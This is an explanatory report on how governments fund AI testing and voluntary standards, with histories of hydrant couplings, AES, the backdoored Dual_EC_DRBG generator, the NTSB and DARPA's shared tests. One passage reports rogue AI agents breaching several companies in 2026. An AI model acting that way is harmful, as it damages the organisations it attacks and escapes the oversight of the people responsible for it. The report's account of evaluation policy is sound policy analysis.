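# Government funding of AI evaluation and standards without binding deployment rules

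## What is being funded, and why would a government pay for it?

Government funding of AI evaluation and standards is a policy under which a state pays for tests of AI systems, technical standards, and the research behind both, while developers remain legally free to release a system whatever the tests show. The United Kingdom set up a public testing body, the AI Safety Institute, in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Its American counterpart is a center within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The center was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then CAISI, and has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026.

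### The terms

An *evaluation* is a planned test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can get it to do. A *binding deployment rule* is a legal requirement that a developer must meet before or while it makes a system available. A government can fund evaluations without imposing such a rule, just as it could employ driving examiners and publish the test results without requiring learners to pass before driving alone. Insurers might still make good use of those results.

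A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems, much as a school exam gives every pupil the same questions and marking scheme. Terminology varies. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks and "testing run" for the whole exercise. Others, according to a footnote, call the set of tasks a benchmark and the whole exercise an evaluation.

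A *voluntary standard* is a published specification or practice that nobody is legally required to follow unless a law or contract adopts it. Stationers follow the A4 paper standard, for example, because their customers need paper that fits their printers. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026) uses a narrower definition from the international bodies ISO and IEC, which covers only documents that a recognized body has approved by consensus. Much of what governments now publish about AI testing is guidance that has not gone through this process, so it is a standard only in the broader sense.

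*Measurement science* is research into how to measure something validly, repeatably and with known uncertainty. If a bathroom scale gives three different weights in a minute, its user needs to know how much the readings vary and whether they are consistently too high. Language model scores vary too. NIST researchers applied a statistical technique, the generalized linear mixed model, to evaluation data from 22 leading models on three common benchmarks. In many cases, it estimated the uncertainty around a score more precisely than current methods do. Without an estimate of uncertainty, nobody can tell whether a two-point lead on a leaderboard reflects a real difference between models.

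### Where the money goes

The money takes five main forms, which differ in how close they bring the government to the companies.

Research grants and contracts keep the government furthest from the work. For example, Lane, a professor emerita at New York University, wrote her report under an agreement with NIST. It outlines how one might find out whether AI standards do any good. She started from the premise that no formal or shared method yet exists for measuring their effect on innovation and trust.

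Government laboratories do the work with their own staff. NIST began with automated fingerprint identification in the late 1960s and, by its own count, has since run hundreds of evaluations of thousands of systems. Its scientists do not expect to find a single meaningful metric for all of AI. In an undated draft, NIST limited its aim to doing basic research on measurement and running evaluations for the settings where the need is greatest. Choosing those settings is partly a political decision.

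In a shared test, a sponsor gives many teams the same task, data and scoring rule and compares their results. NIST launched such a program, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, in July 2026. It runs volunteers' models on blind data in a sequestered environment so that developers cannot train their systems on the test items. The first three tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and NIST also invites outside groups to contribute datasets. NIST describes itself as a neutral party and tests only what owners submit. This rule presumably helps keep companies willing to take part, but it also allows a company with something to hide to stay away.

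Written guidance is closer to companies' daily practice, though no law requires companies to follow the two drafts described here. In January 2026 CAISI published a draft on how to run automated benchmarks, intended for technical staff at AI developers, firms that deploy AI and outside evaluators. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents the draft as a step toward voluntary adoption of common practices. A second draft followed on November 24, 2026, on measuring uplift, or how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the tools they already had. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced that draft, and its title uses "SI" because the agency now writes "super intelligence" where it used to write "AI".

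Under a testing agreement, a company gives a public body access to a model, sometimes before release. In August 2026, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached several companies, the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing the hacking capabilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Governments also make agreements with evaluators. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a benchmark from the company Scale AI that should help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry.

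In all five cases a developer can decline and still release its model. Under a licensing regime, it would need the state's permission to release. Mandatory testing falls between the two, since the developer needs no permission but breaks the law if it skips the test. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the EU AI Act as requiring providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them under standardized protocols. The British institute has no comparable power. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) stated that the institute was not a regulator, would not designate any system as safe and would not be responsible for release decisions.

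### The economic case

Suppose, using invented figures, that a good suite of tests for some hazard costs 4 million to build, and that each of ten firms would gain 1 million from having it, through fewer accidents and easier sales. The firms would gain 10 million in total, so the suite is worth building. But a firm that builds it alone loses 3 million. If all ten split the bill, they pay 0.4 million each and come out 0.6 million ahead. If one firm drops out, the other nine still profit after paying about 0.44 million each, so they may well go ahead, and the firm that dropped out gains the full 1 million for nothing. Every firm would rather be the one that drops out, so the suite may never be built. If a government instead taxes each firm 0.4 million and builds the suite, all ten are better off.

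A public good is one that people can use without leaving less for others, and whose owner cannot exclude those who don't pay. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) states in general form the argument that private builders spend too little on benchmarks. Let V be the social value of a valid benchmark and α the fraction of V that its builder can capture, with α below 1. Society does best to keep spending until the last dollar adds just a dollar of V. A private builder stops sooner, when the last dollar adds just a dollar of αV. In the paper's example, α is one tenth and an incomplete test suite is useless, so a lone builder spends nothing. The proof is sound given its assumptions, but it does not estimate how large the shortfall is in practice.

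Their model also explains why the bill keeps coming back. They write the power of a test question to tell good models from better ones as

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

where θ is the difficulty of the question, c is the capability of the best current models, and z, between 0 and 1, is the question's exposure, for instance because it has leaked into training data. The function φ peaks where θ equals c. A question that every model answers correctly separates nobody, and neither does one that they all fail. As models improve, c rises past the old questions and the benchmark wears out. Systems passed human performance on SuperGLUE, a well-known language benchmark, within eighteen months of its introduction. So the 4 million in the example is closer to a subscription than to a purchase. The subscription probably gets dearer too, since harder questions need rarer experts. On micro1, a platform that hires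 professionals for AI training and evaluation work, the pay premium for the hardest quarter of tasks ran about 28 percentage points above that for the easiest quarter. The company trades in that kind of labor, so one would want the figure from somewhere else as well.

Esposito and Zhang treat a benchmark as a public good, from which nobody can exclude non-payers, but they also recommend keeping the live questions secret. Whoever holds secret questions can charge for admission, as examination boards do, so a held-out test is not a pure public good. Link and Scott (2012), in *The Theory and Practice of Public-Sector R&D Economic Impact Analysis*, a study for NIST, more accurately call measurement and test methods "quasi-public" goods. In their account, industry will pay for some of this work, but too little, because the methods have economic value only when everybody uses the same ones and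 no single firm can collect all of that value. Even the owner of a secret test cannot charge customers and rivals to read a score once someone has published it.

Economists also name causes of underinvestment other than free-riding. Tassey (2005), in *Underinvestment in Public Good Technologies*, lists four: complexity, timing, economies of scale and scope, and spillovers (benefits that go to others). The ten firms illustrate spillovers and, to a lesser degree, scale, since one suite for ten models costs less than ten suites.

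The firms could fund the suite themselves by signing a contract that binds only if all ten sign. Each firm would then have a reason to join, because refusing would end the project. This seems quite workable for ten companies that know one another, but it works much less well when the gains go to thousands of customers and the public, who can't all negotiate together. A tax credit is another alternative. In 1995 the American Institute of Physics reported the claim by opponents of government technology programs that tax breaks would cure underinvestment, along with NIST's reply that tax breaks increase the research firms already do but are poor at changing the kind of research they do. NIST had a budget to defend, but the arithmetic of the example supports its reply. A lone firm would need a credit of at least 75 percent before building the suite made financial sense, so the government would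 pay at least 3 million of the 4 million while the firm chose the questions.

Developers have an interest in good results, so it matters who chooses the questions. Esposito and Zhang add to their model a firm that can put effort into influencing a benchmark's design, and find that its incentive to do so grows with the stakes attached to the score. Without falsifying anything, the firm can favor tests on which its own systems do well, or leave out kinds of failure that would make them look bad. This is a separate reason for public funding, and it applies even when free-riding is not a problem. Ten firms that pooled their money to build a test suite might build one that all ten were comfortable with. The UK government complained in 2023 that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading companies, where no outsider could verify the results.

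Keeping the questions secret helps, though perhaps not in every case. Dave and colleagues compared public and private benchmarks in a simulated market of six AI providers, using language models as the companies' strategists in some runs. Privacy narrowed the gap between scores and users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. They offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses, and it should be treated only as that.

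The last argument for government funding is that some evaluations require classified knowledge. To judge whether a model's advice would help someone build a weapon, an evaluator has to know which steps in building it are hard, and governments classify much of that knowledge. The UK government concluded that only governments can run evaluations on matters of national security. But secrecy only requires a government to supply the knowledge and control who sees it, so a contractor with security clearance could still write the test.

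### The 2021 proposal

Two years before the British institute opened, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed much of this in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. Jess Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark at the AI developer Anthropic. They pointed out that governments used inflation figures to steer the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but learned about AI by occasionally calling experts together, which was too slow. They wanted governments to measure AI by gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and to monitor it by repeating the same measurements over time to detect changes.

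One half of Whittlestone and Clark's plan concerned systems already in use, and their main example was face analysis. In 2018 an academic project called Gender Shades found that commercial computer vision systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response. The following year NIST tested more than a hundred face recognition systems and found significant demographic disparities. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to make such one-off audits continuous. Where no usable measure existed, as for some kinds of robustness, governments would pay researchers to create one.

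The other half concerned technology still in development. Governments would count publications to see which fields were attracting attention, follow scores on the benchmarks that researchers already used, and estimate the computing power and money behind leading results. They could learn more by comparing measures than from any single one. For example, ImageNet, a standard set of pictures for testing image recognition, has harder variants that use deliberately awkward photographs, or cartoons and sculptures instead. If scores rise on the original but lag on the variants, capability is improving faster than reliability, and a funding agency might act on that.

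They favored a hybrid in which government would set the objectives, keep the core datasets and tools, and hand parts of the work to universities or companies through grants and contracts. They advised starting with small pilots, such as a competition to find vulnerabilities in widely used vision systems, with each pilot serving a named policy need. They worried that a measurement body might never quite connect to the parts of government that make decisions.

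They also predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would deploy systems that harmed third parties, and the state would lack the tools to respond. The gap in knowledge between industry and government would widen until a deployment surprised policymakers and they legislated in a hurry. Without public measurement schemes, the private sector would create its own to serve narrow commercial interests.

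In their 2021 plan, Whittlestone and Clark wanted officials to test what any ordinary customer could buy, not to seek privileged access to companies' systems, though they allowed for confidential exchanges about emerging security threats. Today's testing agreements give governments much more access, and so depend on companies' goodwill in a way the 2021 plan mostly did not. The first use of measurement on Whittlestone and Clark's list was checking whether deployed systems conform to regulation, so they were not offering it as a substitute for law. They also hoped for less forceful tools, such as public rankings modeled on the Energy Star label for efficient appliances. They left open the dispute over whether measurement does enough when no rule backs it.

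Supporters of the policy rely on examples as evidence, and the best one only partly supports their case. Gender Shades led a company to change its product without legal compulsion, as supporters hope such work will, but academics ran the project. The government contributed earlier, through a NIST dataset and method that the project built on.

### Could private evaluators do it instead?

Much shared AI testing already happens outside government. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) lists a leaderboard from the company Hugging Face, software from the research group EleutherAI, Stanford University's HELM and the work of the industry consortium MLCommons. It describes the comparable public efforts in Britain and the United States as nascent. Governments also expect private evaluators to do much of the testing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation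 and Science wrote its guidance for private evaluators, whom it considers crucial.

People build tests for reputation, for research, or to sell something, so the public-good argument is wrong if it means that nobody would build a test unless the state paid. But private funding will tend to fall short when a test is expensive, needs constant renewal, and mostly benefits people who will never pay for it. Whether a given test fits that description is an empirical question, and Link and Scott told NIST to make sure that a significant gap exists before spending anything. They also recommended asking whether public investment produces the technology more efficiently than private investment would. According to Lane, the methods to answer that question for AI standards are still missing, so the case for public funding rests more on theory than on measured returns.

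Developers' interests are also still a reason for public involvement, though more for government to pay for testing than to do it. Dave and colleagues note that evaluators may face a conflict of interest when they take money from the companies they evaluate or sell them other services. In response, evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for independent work, which cover access to models, payment that depends on the outcome, and when an evaluator should step aside. If every evaluator met these conditions, the objection to private testing would be much weaker. A public grant to a private evaluator would also address its financial dependence on developers, without adding civil servants. Public employment doesn't guarantee independence either. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports concerns about staff there answering to the White House.

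The argument from classified knowledge holds up almost entirely, but it applies only to tests that need such knowledge, mainly those for weapons and some kinds of cyberattack. It does not show that a government should also test models for, say, bias in hiring.

Whittlestone and Clark also argued that keeping part of the work in-house would give the public sector people who can analyze the technology. A ministry that buys all its evaluations from private evaluators still needs someone on staff who can tell a careful evaluation from a careless one, and people learn to do that largely by running evaluations themselves.

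## What did public standards and safety bodies achieve before AI without forcing anyone to comply?

American public bodies have worked through measurement and persuasion for more than a century. Their record is a better guide than theory to whether people will adopt voluntary standards or follow nonbinding recommendations.

Congress founded the National Bureau of Standards in 1901 to maintain the country's units of measurement and calibrate instruments against them. The bureau had laboratories but could not force a factory or a town to do anything. One of the first public problems it worked on was plumbing. A 1965 act brought it into computing by authorizing the Commerce Department to recommend uniform standards for the government's own data processing. Congress renamed the bureau NIST in 1988, and it became known in AI for its shared tests of speech, search and face recognition.

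### Fire-hose couplings

On February 7, 1904, a fire started in Baltimore's business district. Engine companies from Washington arrived by train within a few hours and found that their hoses did not fit the city's hydrants. Crews came from as far away as New York, but only some could connect. The fire burned for thirty hours and destroyed 1,526 buildings. *Major U.S. Cities Using National Standard Fire Hydrants* (Seck and Evans, 2004) traces the mismatch to hydrant manufacturers. Each patented its own design, including the threads, and the differences protected it from competition.

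Fire engineers meeting in St. Louis in 1874 urged every department to install standard hose couplings and to keep adapters for visits to places without them, according to the Bureau of Standards' *National Standard Hose Couplings*. Insurers and the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private body, were also campaigning for a standard before the Baltimore fire but got little support.

The bureau contributed a survey, in which its employee Albert Merrill found about 600 sizes and variations of hose coupling across the country. In 1905 the NFPA adopted a standard that, according to NIST's *History*, drew on the bureau's data. It specified a 2.5-inch hose connection with 7.5 threads to the inch, and a 4.5-inch connection for pumper engines with 4 threads to the inch. Fire chiefs, waterworks engineers and insurers endorsed it.

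Towns could endorse the standard at little cost, but refitting their equipment was expensive. By 1914, only 287 of the country's 8,000 cities and towns had conforming equipment, less than 4 percent. Three years later, 897 cities had agreed to adopt the standard and 390 were using it. The number using it reached 700 in 1924. By 2004, a century after the fire, 18 of the 48 most populous cities complied fully.

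A town had to pay for new hydrants immediately, but they helped only in a rare disaster, and the benefit went partly to its neighbors. Some cities changed their hydrants only after a major fire of their own. Oakland still had 3-inch hydrant connections in October 1991, when engines with standard 2.5-inch couplings arrived to fight a fire that killed 25 people. The city then replaced all its hydrants.

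Still, the count of fully compliant cities makes the result look worse than it was. About 40 of the 48 cities had the standard connection for small hoses, and most of the cities that fell short of full compliance did so only on the pumper outlet. Fire districts next to an area with different hydrants now carry adaptors, much as the engineers of 1874 had advised. A town with adaptors gets most of the benefit of the standard without adopting it, which probably explains some of the delay. Seck and Evans found no central record of hydrant specifications and got most of their data from a manufacturer.

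### Leaving standards to private bodies

The arrangement of 1905, in which the government measured and a private body wrote the standard, later became federal policy. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies, which are mostly private organizations like the NFPA, instead of writing their own. An agency may decline to use a private standard that would conflict with the law or be impractical, but it must explain why to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The act also made NIST responsible for coordinating public and private work on standards.

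OMB's Circular A-119 tells agencies how to apply the policy. It describes a consensus body as one that is open to interested parties, balances their interests, follows due process and hears appeals. The act and the circular govern what agencies do when they buy things or write rules, and neither obliges a company to follow any standard. The government saves the cost of writing standards, and its suppliers don't have to make separate products for it. The obvious risk is that companies with a lot at stake can send more people to more meetings.

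### An open competition for a cipher

NIST said in the 1990s that it would issue its own computing standards only for compelling federal needs, and it decided that replacing the government's aging cipher, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), was such a need. DES dated from 1977 and had about 72 quadrillion possible keys. In 1999 a team using almost 100,000 networked computers found the right one in just over 22 hours. Companies could already choose among several other ciphers, but none had become the established successor.

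Many in the industry also distrusted DES because they suspected it had a secret way in. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, had worked on the design with IBM and reportedly made changes it did not explain.

In September 1997 NIST opened a contest to choose a new encryption standard. Anyone in the world could enter a cipher, provided that they published it and charged no royalties. NIST received 21 submissions and accepted 15, from companies and researchers in a dozen countries. Cryptographers tried to break them in public, at conferences in California and Rome and on discussion pages that NIST set up for each candidate. Five reached the final round. In October 2000 NIST picked Rijndael, by the Belgian researchers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. Three other finalists had received a "high" rating for security margin and Rijndael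 only "adequate", but Rijndael was consistently fast and needed little memory. It became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001.

NIST calls AES a voluntary standard, and only federal agencies are legally required to use ciphers that NIST has approved. *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996-2017* (Leech, Ferris and Scott, 2018) explains why private companies adopted it anyway. The federal government buys a great deal of technology, and companies need a certificate from a NIST testing program to sell it encryption. By the end of 2017, the program had issued 2,521 certificates for products that included AES. Laws passed between 1996 and 2004 also required health care, finance and other industries to encrypt data, and those industries looked to established standards. AES was free and about six times faster than Triple DES, a stopgap that runs the older DES cipher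 three times.

Even so, adoption took years. In a survey by Leech and colleagues, private organizations on average first used AES in their data centers in 2010 and finished switching in 2014. More than three quarters believed the switch required significant hardware or software upgrades. Public bodies started in 2009 on average, but their earlier start is weak evidence about the effect of compulsion, because only seven federal respondents gave dates and the rules let agencies keep using Triple DES.

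The same survey produced the best-known figure about AES, a benefit of $250 billion to the US economy. NIST commissioned the study, for which Leech and colleagues asked organizations in early 2018 what they would have had to spend if AES had never existed. They assumed that without AES, several ciphers would have competed until about 2005, and that supporting more than one would have caused some trouble even after that. They received 169 replies, 74 of which contained enough numbers to use directly.

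For those 74 respondents, benefits came to $875 million, against $30.6 million in costs to NIST, with both sums discounted at 7 percent a year to their value in 1996. That is a return of about 29 to 1. Leech and colleagues then estimated benefits for the other 95 respondents from their industry and type of organization, and scaled the results up to seven sectors of the economy using

sector benefit = respondents' benefit ÷ respondents' share of the sector's jobs

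The 13 respondents in health care had an estimated $555 million in benefits and employed 0.446 percent of the sector's workers. Dividing the benefits by that share gives about $124 billion, so about half of the $250 billion total is extrapolated from 13 replies. The total also includes interest at 7 percent, so a dollar saved in 1998 counts as about $3.60 in 2017.

Leech and colleagues consider $250 billion a lower bound, since many respondents described benefits that they could not put a price on. The estimate may instead be too high, because many of the invitations went out through security associations, with a note from NIST's chief cybersecurity adviser, and people who valued AES had more reason to answer. The benefit-to-cost ratio also counts only NIST's spending and leaves out what users paid to switch. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who had helped design one of the losing finalists,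 wrote in *AES Resulted in a $250-Billion Economic Benefit* (2018) that he had no idea how to begin assessing the study's quality. The figure for the 74 respondents is much easier to defend. Even if nine tenths of the benefits they reported did not exist, the rest would be nearly three times what NIST spent.

### A random-number generator nobody should have trusted

AES earned trust because NIST let everyone attack the candidates. A few years later NIST accepted a design from NSA largely on faith.

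Encryption keys come from random-number generators, and anyone who can predict a generator's output can defeat most of the encryption that relies on it. In 2006 NIST published guidance that offered four generators, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which came from the NSA. Dual_EC_DRBG keeps a secret number s and uses two public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve (a curve whose points can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers). At each step it outputs most of the x-coordinate of the point sQ, then uses the x-coordinate of sP as its next secret number.

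Suppose that whoever chose the points made P equal to eQ and kept the number e. That person can see the output, try all the possibilities for the few missing digits to recover sQ, and multiply by e:

e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP

This reveals the next secret number, and so all later output. Anyone else would have to work out e from P and Q, which is impractical. The NSA supplied the P and Q in the standard.

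Researchers noticed in 2005 that such a trapdoor was possible. In 2006, others showed that the generator's output was slightly biased and so failed statistical tests for randomness. A panel member argues in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, that either discovery should have ruled the generator out. NIST kept it at NSA's urging. Discarding more of the output would have removed the bias and, as researchers later realized, closed the trapdoor, but NSA insisted this was unnecessary. NIST had no elliptic-curve specialist on its staff at the time.

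Starting from a private committee's draft did not safeguard NIST's guidance. The draft came from X9, a financial-industry standards group in which NIST and NSA both took part. Some companies had already built products to it, which became an argument against changing it. The panel member observed that committees work by compromise and often accept a proposal that seems harmless if one backer pushes hard for it. Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, an account from inside NIST, adds that the editors ignored or played down outside criticism.

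In September 2013, news reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that NSA had planted the weakness. Within days, NIST told people to stop using the generator. The panel member thought a trapdoor was "highly likely" but believed that NIST had acted in good faith. A NIST employee told the panel that the agency had asked whether there was a trapdoor, when it should have asked whether to standardize anything that could have one.

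The freedom to ignore NIST's recommendations turned out to be useful. FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014) reported that the random number generator was not widely used because experts had long suspected it. But the suspicion spread to other work, including elliptic curves that NIST recommended for digital signatures. NSA had chosen the starting values for those curves, though a panel member knew of no evidence that NSA had weakened them.

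The visiting committee told NIST to hire more experts, hold open competitions where appropriate, and put itself in a position to reject NSA's advice. The law directs NIST to consult others such as NSA, as the agency pointed out, so it could not stop asking for that advice. Kelsey described new rules on authorship, public comments and record-keeping, but doubted they would be enough without more independent expertise and a change in the agency's culture.

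### Accident investigators who cannot make rules

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aircraft accident in the United States and serious rail, road, pipeline and marine accidents. It can compel witnesses and companies to give evidence but cannot order anyone to change anything. It makes recommendations to whoever is best placed to act, and has issued more than 15,800 since 1967, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*.

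The National Transportation Safety Board made one recent set of three recommendations after a DHC-3 Otter seaplane crashed in Washington State in September 2022, killing all ten people aboard. A missing lock ring had allowed part of the tail's control system to unscrew in flight. The board asked the manufacturer to improve its maintenance instructions. The company rewrote its manual to require mechanics to replace the ring whenever they repair or take apart the mechanism, and it warned operators about unapproved seals that made correct assembly harder. The board closed all three recommendations as satisfied in April 2026.

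Many recommendations go to the Department of Transportation (DOT), which includes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The department may refuse a recommendation, but under the U.S. Code's *Secretary of Transportation's responses to safety recommendations*, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and state whether the department will adopt it in full, in part or not at all. An order from DOT (2026) shortens the deadline to 30 days for urgent recommendations. The board's public database includes the correspondence, so anyone can look up a refusal and the reasons for it.

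People easily mistake the NTSB's high acceptance rate for the share of its safety recommendations that have been carried out. The aviation outlet AIN, for example, reported in *NTSB* (2007) that 82 percent "have been implemented". The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) lists acceptance rates of 80.5 percent in 1988 and 82.2 percent in 2008. The rate moved so little in between that it must be a running total.

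The definitions in the NTSB's *Status Explanation* show the difference. "Acceptable action" means that the recipient has finished the work, while "acceptable response" means that it has a plan which would satisfy the board once completed. The acceptance rate counts both. By the mid-2000s the board had sent the Department of Transportation 6,640 recommendations. The department had completed 4,481 to the board's satisfaction and had acceptable plans for another 419. The board judged the response unacceptable in 1,096 cases, some of them still open. So the rate was

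(4,481 + 419) ÷ (4,481 + 419 + 1,096) = 81.7 percent

The 82 percent figure leaves out 118 recommendations that still awaited a response and 526 that the board had closed because something newer had replaced them, events had made them moot, or the recipient had persuaded the board to reconsider. The department had completed about 67 percent of all the recommendations issued, which is still an impressive record for a board that cannot require action.

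The rate also counts every recommendation equally, whether it concerns a line in a manual or equipment for a whole fleet, and it doesn't measure delay. *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations* (Roggow, 2025) notes that nobody has set a standard for how quickly recipients should act, and that systematic research on the recommendations has been scarce since a review of the years up to 1995.

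ADS-B In shows how much delay in adopting a safety recommendation can matter. The system receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast and can warn pilots of a collision. At a hearing covered in the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* (2026), National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) chair Jennifer Homendy said the board had recommended 17 times since 2006 that the system be required. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Homendy (2026) told lawmakers that with ADS-B In, the helicopter's crew, who got no alert, could have had one 48 seconds before the collision, and the airliner's pilots would have had 59 seconds' warning instead of 19.5.

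The investigation led to 50 more recommendations. In February 2026, the NTSB (2026) complained to congressional leaders that a bill written in response would not implement many of them, including the one on ADS-B In. The FAA told the board that it was reviewing how many arrivals to allow per hour at the airport, but The Air Current reported that any change would have to wait for an analysis in 2027. In July, Homendy was still pressing for action in her *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (2026).

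In its recommendation on ADS-B In, the NTSB asks the FAA for a binding rule, as it does in a number of its recommendations. The FAA can decline, but airlines must comply with any rule it issues. The NTSB's record is therefore evidence that an independent investigator can influence a regulator, but much weaker evidence that an investigator could be effective without one.

### Crash-test stars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets binding safety standards, and manufacturers may not sell new cars that fail them. Since the late 1970s it has also bought new cars, crashed them and published the results. For years it ran the frontal rating test at 35 miles an hour while the binding standard required 30, so a car had to absorb about 36 percent more energy in the rating test. NHTSA introduced its five-star scale with the 1994 models. A manufacturer can legally sell a one-star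 car, though Congress later required the window sticker to show its stars.

Manufacturers had a commercial reason to exceed the legal minimum, and they did. By the late 2000s most new cars earned four or five stars in NHTSA's crash tests, and the agency made the tests harder for 2011 models. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the ratings, because the binding rules became stricter over the same period. Airbags, for example, became compulsory in the 1990s.

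### Why people complied, and how AI compares

Of the successful cases, fire-hose couplings relied most on persuasion and took the longest to reach full adoption. Some form of compulsion was also available in the others, including federal purchasing rules, encryption laws, FAA regulation and NHTSA's own standards. These few cases can't prove that persuasion needs such support, particularly since hydrants last for decades and towns had adaptors, which could also explain the slow adoption of standard couplings. But AES and the NTSB are poor examples of voluntary measures working alone.

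Adoption also depended on cost and on who benefited. AES gave its users a free, fast cipher that protected their own data. A public AI benchmark is similar, since a developer can run it cheaply and learn something about its own model. Delaying a model because of a bad result is more like replacing a town's hydrants, because the developer pays and much of the benefit goes to other people. Developers will therefore probably adopt testing methods much more readily than they act on the results.

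In some ways, a voluntary standard is easier to spread in AI than it was for hydrants. A few companies build the most capable models, so there are far fewer organizations to persuade than 8,000 towns, and they can change software faster than a city can dig up its streets. But these companies replace their models within months. About 17 years passed between the call for AES candidates and the average private data center's last conversion, and a testing standard that took anywhere near that long would arrive many model generations too late.

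The older bodies also had firmer evidence than AI testers have. Connecting two couplings shows whether they fit, and a laboratory can check a cipher by encrypting and decrypting known data. The NTSB usually has wreckage and the legal power to examine it, and NHTSA can buy any car on the market. A government tester can likewise buy access to a released AI model, but needs the developer's cooperation to test one before release. Testing for dangerous capabilities also aims to prevent the first disaster, whereas Baltimore and Oakland changed their hydrants after disasters of their own.

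Dual_EC_DRBG is the most uncomfortable comparison, because the US government's AI testing center is part of NIST. NIST may have to rely on intelligence agencies for tests that need classified knowledge, just as it relied on NSA for elliptic curves. NIST could invite anyone to attack the AES candidates because a good cipher stays secure when its design is public, but outsiders can't scrutinize a test with secret questions in the same way. They have to take more of the work on trust, and NIST needs enough experts of its own to know when the agencies advising it are wrong.

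## How did research agencies steer AI by paying for shared tests?

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays for research the US military might one day use. It does not regulate anyone, but in the late 1980s it changed how speech and language researchers worked by giving them all the same tests and considering the results when it decided what to fund. Most current methods of comparing AI models descend from those tests.

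### Why DARPA wanted tests

Early AI researchers promised a great deal. In 1966, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose work DARPA supported, asked a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026, *The Benchmarking Epistemology*).

Language research had similar troubles. Also in 1966, a committee under John Pierce, an engineer and executive at Bell Labs, told the government to fund machine translation only for realistic and fairly short-range goals. Writing on his own three years later, Pierce said that most people in speech recognition behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". They built elaborate systems that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and nobody learned anything definite from the failure. DARPA still paid for a speech program in the early 1970s. But according to the linguist Mark Liberman,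 there was no US research funding for either speech recognition or machine translation from 1975 to 1986.

Later experience supports Pierce's complaint. *A General Architecture for Text Engineering (GATE)* (Cunningham, Gaizauskas and Wilks, 1995) describes a computer grammar of English that one of the three began in 1985. Within two years it was perhaps the largest of its type anywhere, and it looked almost complete to a linguist reading it. But when they ran it on sentences picked at random from a newspaper, it gave a full and unique analysis of virtually none.

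Funding made the problem worse. Church and Hestness (2019) explain in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* that researchers won each grant by promising more than they had for the last, so they declared the old problems solved at the end of every round. When Church was preparing a paper in the 1980s on labeling words as nouns, verbs and so on, colleagues advised him to work on something else, saying that this problem and everything else in syntax had been solved.

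Charles Wayne, a program manager at DARPA, revived the funding in 1986 by offering shared tests instead of promises. The National Bureau of Standards, soon to become NIST, would score the tests as a neutral body. Officials who couldn't judge a theory of grammar could still see whether the error rate had fallen since the previous year. Wayne also spent a lot of time finding government offices that wanted the technology and working out what they and the researchers would each accept.

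Fred Jelinek, who led speech research at IBM, contributed much of the method. His group treated transcription as a statistical problem, which required large amounts of recorded speech and a numerical score to improve. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes Jelinek as a driver of what became known as the *common task framework*, in which competitors train their systems on public data and submit them to a referee.

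Many researchers disliked the idea of shared tests. Engineers who agreed with Pierce thought that no amount of measurement would rescue a hopeless project, and speech researchers complained that being tested was like being back in first grade.

### The procedure

A shared test starts with a task narrow enough to score, such as writing down the words in a set of recordings, rather than one as broad as understanding speech. The sponsor then pays people to produce correct answers for a large set of examples, releases most of them as training data, and withholds the rest for testing.

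When the test begins, each team receives the held-back recordings without the answers, runs its system and returns the output by a deadline. NIST scores every entry with the same program. The teams then meet at a workshop to compare results and explain their methods. A few months later, they start again with new test data and often a harder task.

Withholding test data stops a team from tuning its system to the answers, and central scoring stops it from choosing the measure that makes its work look best. The workshop may matter as much as either, because losing teams learn how the winner did it and can copy the method before the next round, so good ideas spread quickly even among competitors.

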